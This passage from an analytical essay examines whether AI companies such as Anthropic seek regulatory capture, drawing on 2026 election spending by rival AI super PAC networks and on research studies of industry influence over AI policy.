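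Two networks supplied this money. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

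Anthropic supports the Public First network somewhat indirectly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The company has given millions, including one gift of $20 million, to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. This condition has limited force because, if Anthropic's gift pays for the nonprofit's staff and policy work, other donors who would have covered those costs can give to the super PACs instead.

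The $79 million apparently excludes any spending by Innovation Council Action, one of the groups Johnston found attacking safety advocates online, because it belongs to neither network. The figure also excludes state races. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state politicians friendly to the AI industry. That planned spending is more than four times what Public First spent on its most expensive congressional race, and it targets the level of government that passed the existing AI safety laws.

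#### The Bores race

That congressional race was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge analyzed election filings and found a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

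Bores came second, so Leading the Future could claim to have punished a legislator for regulating AI. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the result gave the industry no ally in Congress. Advocates of regulation spent nearly twice as much as their opponents in this race, the most expensive fight between the two networks, so they are not always the poorer side.

The race is relevant to the rent-seeking charge because two groups of wealthy technology investors and executives were spending money to promote opposite policies. If Public First represents Anthropic's commercial interests, then Leading the Future equally represents those of OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz.

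### The November 2026 elections

After the New York primary, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI that might take their jobs or "maybe kill us all". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

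Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in important races.

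Public First, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but the election went so badly for their party that these defeats are weak evidence of AI's effect on the vote. Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that pro-safety groups did well and strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Transformer shares a major funder with several safety groups, though a partisan for those groups would have been tempted to leave out the point that AI decided few votes.

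News reports often combined AI money with cryptocurrency money, which made the AI industry's losses look larger than they were. The two industries' super PACs spent $250 million, of which $170.5 million came from crypto, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the two industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, at a cost of $74.7 million. Crypto groups spent at least $58.6 million on three losing candidates.

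Win rates can overstate a super PAC's influence. Crypto's main super PAC network boasted of winning 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the network's candidate was the favourite in 74 of them. In competitive races it won 10 of 18. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Such spending can still buy the industry goodwill from politicians who would have won without it.

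The elections could change what companies obtain from 2027. None of the three main federal proposals on frontier AI in December 2026 would override stronger state laws, although Leading the Future had spent the year pushing for that. But Trump can veto any bill that passes, so if he already opposes new rules, the industry doesn't need a friendly majority in Congress to stop them.

### What research has found about industry influence

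Evidence from bills and elections misses influence that happens in private meetings or through the information officials receive. To study that influence, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts who had seen it, including a congressional staffer, academics and think tank leaders. They excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

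Most of the experts who discussed the content of policy feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Some worried that the rules would put goals such as innovation ahead of others, such as the rights of people AI harms. Only three interviewees talked about companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and two doubted it. One said AI companies had not yet found a business worth protecting. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

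The first of those reasons no longer applies, because Anthropic now earns billions and has listed its shares. The second still has some force. If training a competitive model costs $1 billion, a $2 million compliance bill adds 0.2% to that cost and is unlikely to stop a newcomer.

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. One think tank executive said that voluntary schemes such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later made frameworks of this kind compulsory, so Anthropic may have influenced that law more by adopting its policy in 2023 than by endorsing the bill in 2025.

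The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers showed people a list of possible channels of influence before asking which ones mattered. The study considered only influence by companies, so it can't show whether safety advocates or their donors have captured anything. Its authors worked with RAND, which has received large grants from Good Ventures. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, which may be the study's most useful finding for this dispute.

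#### Capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of capture in 100 news articles. It lists 27 ways a company might escape or weaken regulation, from lobbying and hiring former officials to exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers independently noted which of these each article described and, after settling their disagreements, counted 249 instances.

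Many of the 249 instances involved companies ignoring existing law, such as copyright or privacy law, which is serious but different from obtaining a favourable rule. The total is not a count of captured rules, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The labels were also difficult to assign. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35.

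The results also depended heavily on how the team chose articles. It took 25 from a collection its members had gathered for their relevance to regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The Reuters figure is a better guide to ordinary news coverage, but it probably understates how common lobbying is, because reporters rarely see it.

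The researchers found 11 recurring arguments from companies and officials, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15). Others appealed to the national interest or said that lawmakers didn't understand the technology. None of the 11 was that AI is too dangerous for small companies to build. If companies had mainly been using fear of extinction to obtain favourable rules, one would expect such an argument to be among them. However, the articles end in March 2025, so they don't cover any change in September 2026.

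#### Evidence sent to regulators

American agencies usually invite public comments before making a rule. Critics of industry fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by analysing the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. They extracted the citations with an AI model, sorted most of the sources using fixed rules, such as matching web addresses, and checked samples by hand.

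Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations, and only private individuals cited less. Comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and those from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited two-thirds more than individual companies and relied more on laws and government documents. Some companies may therefore leave the detailed argument to their associations.

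More than half of the commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. Tran and colleagues do not name the 38, but report that 13 were civil society organisations, 10 were businesses, 9 were universities and 6 were trade or coalition groups. Without the names, readers cannot tell whether the civil society organisations include safety nonprofits, their critics, or both. A safety group that repeatedly sends regulators its own research may be creating demand for its expertise, but it may also be the only group that has done the research.

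In the paper's table, 40% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did stand out in that 64% of their citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

None of this shows who persuaded the regulators. Tran and colleagues counted citations without examining how commenters used them, and many of the consultations have not led to a rule. They mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. A company can also make its case at a private dinner instead of citing anything in a public comment.

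### When a favourable rule is capture

A rule can benefit a company without being a result of capture. If a law made every frontier AI company spend $10 million a year on safety tests that Anthropic already runs, a competitor that had skipped the tests would have a new expense that Anthropic would not. According to Wei and colleagues, this would be capture only if industry influence brought about the law and the law went against the public interest.

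If the tests prevent $100 million of damage a year, the public gains from the law, and it is not capture even if Anthropic lobbied for it. If the tests are useless and legislators required them because Anthropic asked, the law is a good example of capture. If legislators required useless tests because the attack on Hugging Face frightened voters, it is a bad law that happens to help Anthropic.

Companies' motives don't settle the matter either. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that a company might support regulation because it sincerely cares about public safety, wants to embarrass a competitor, or wants to force others to bear costs that it already bears. All of these could be true of Anthropic at once.

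The same standard applies when industry defeats a bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, but people with no obvious stake in the companies' profits opposed it too. Nancy Pelosi called it ill-informed, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm academic research and open-source AI. To show that the companies captured the decision, a critic would need evidence that Newsom would have signed the bill without their lobbying, and a good argument that the public would have been better off if he had.

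Accusations of capture can also serve an industry. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations, including Andreessen's, and mention research on how such claims helped justify deregulating taxis and ride-hailing in Boston. Andreessen's firm profits if legislators come to see every AI safety rule as helping its competitors, though this doesn't make him wrong.

The changes to the RAISE Act are probably the best place to look for capture. The cut in the maximum fine helped every company the law covers. Someone could compare the successive drafts with the companies' letters and the dates of their meetings with Hochul's staff. If a trade group's wording appeared in the next draft, that would be much better evidence of influence than OpenAI's approval of the final law. Whether the smaller fine is bad for the public is a separate question that depends on whether $1 million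 is enough to make a company with billions in revenue obey.
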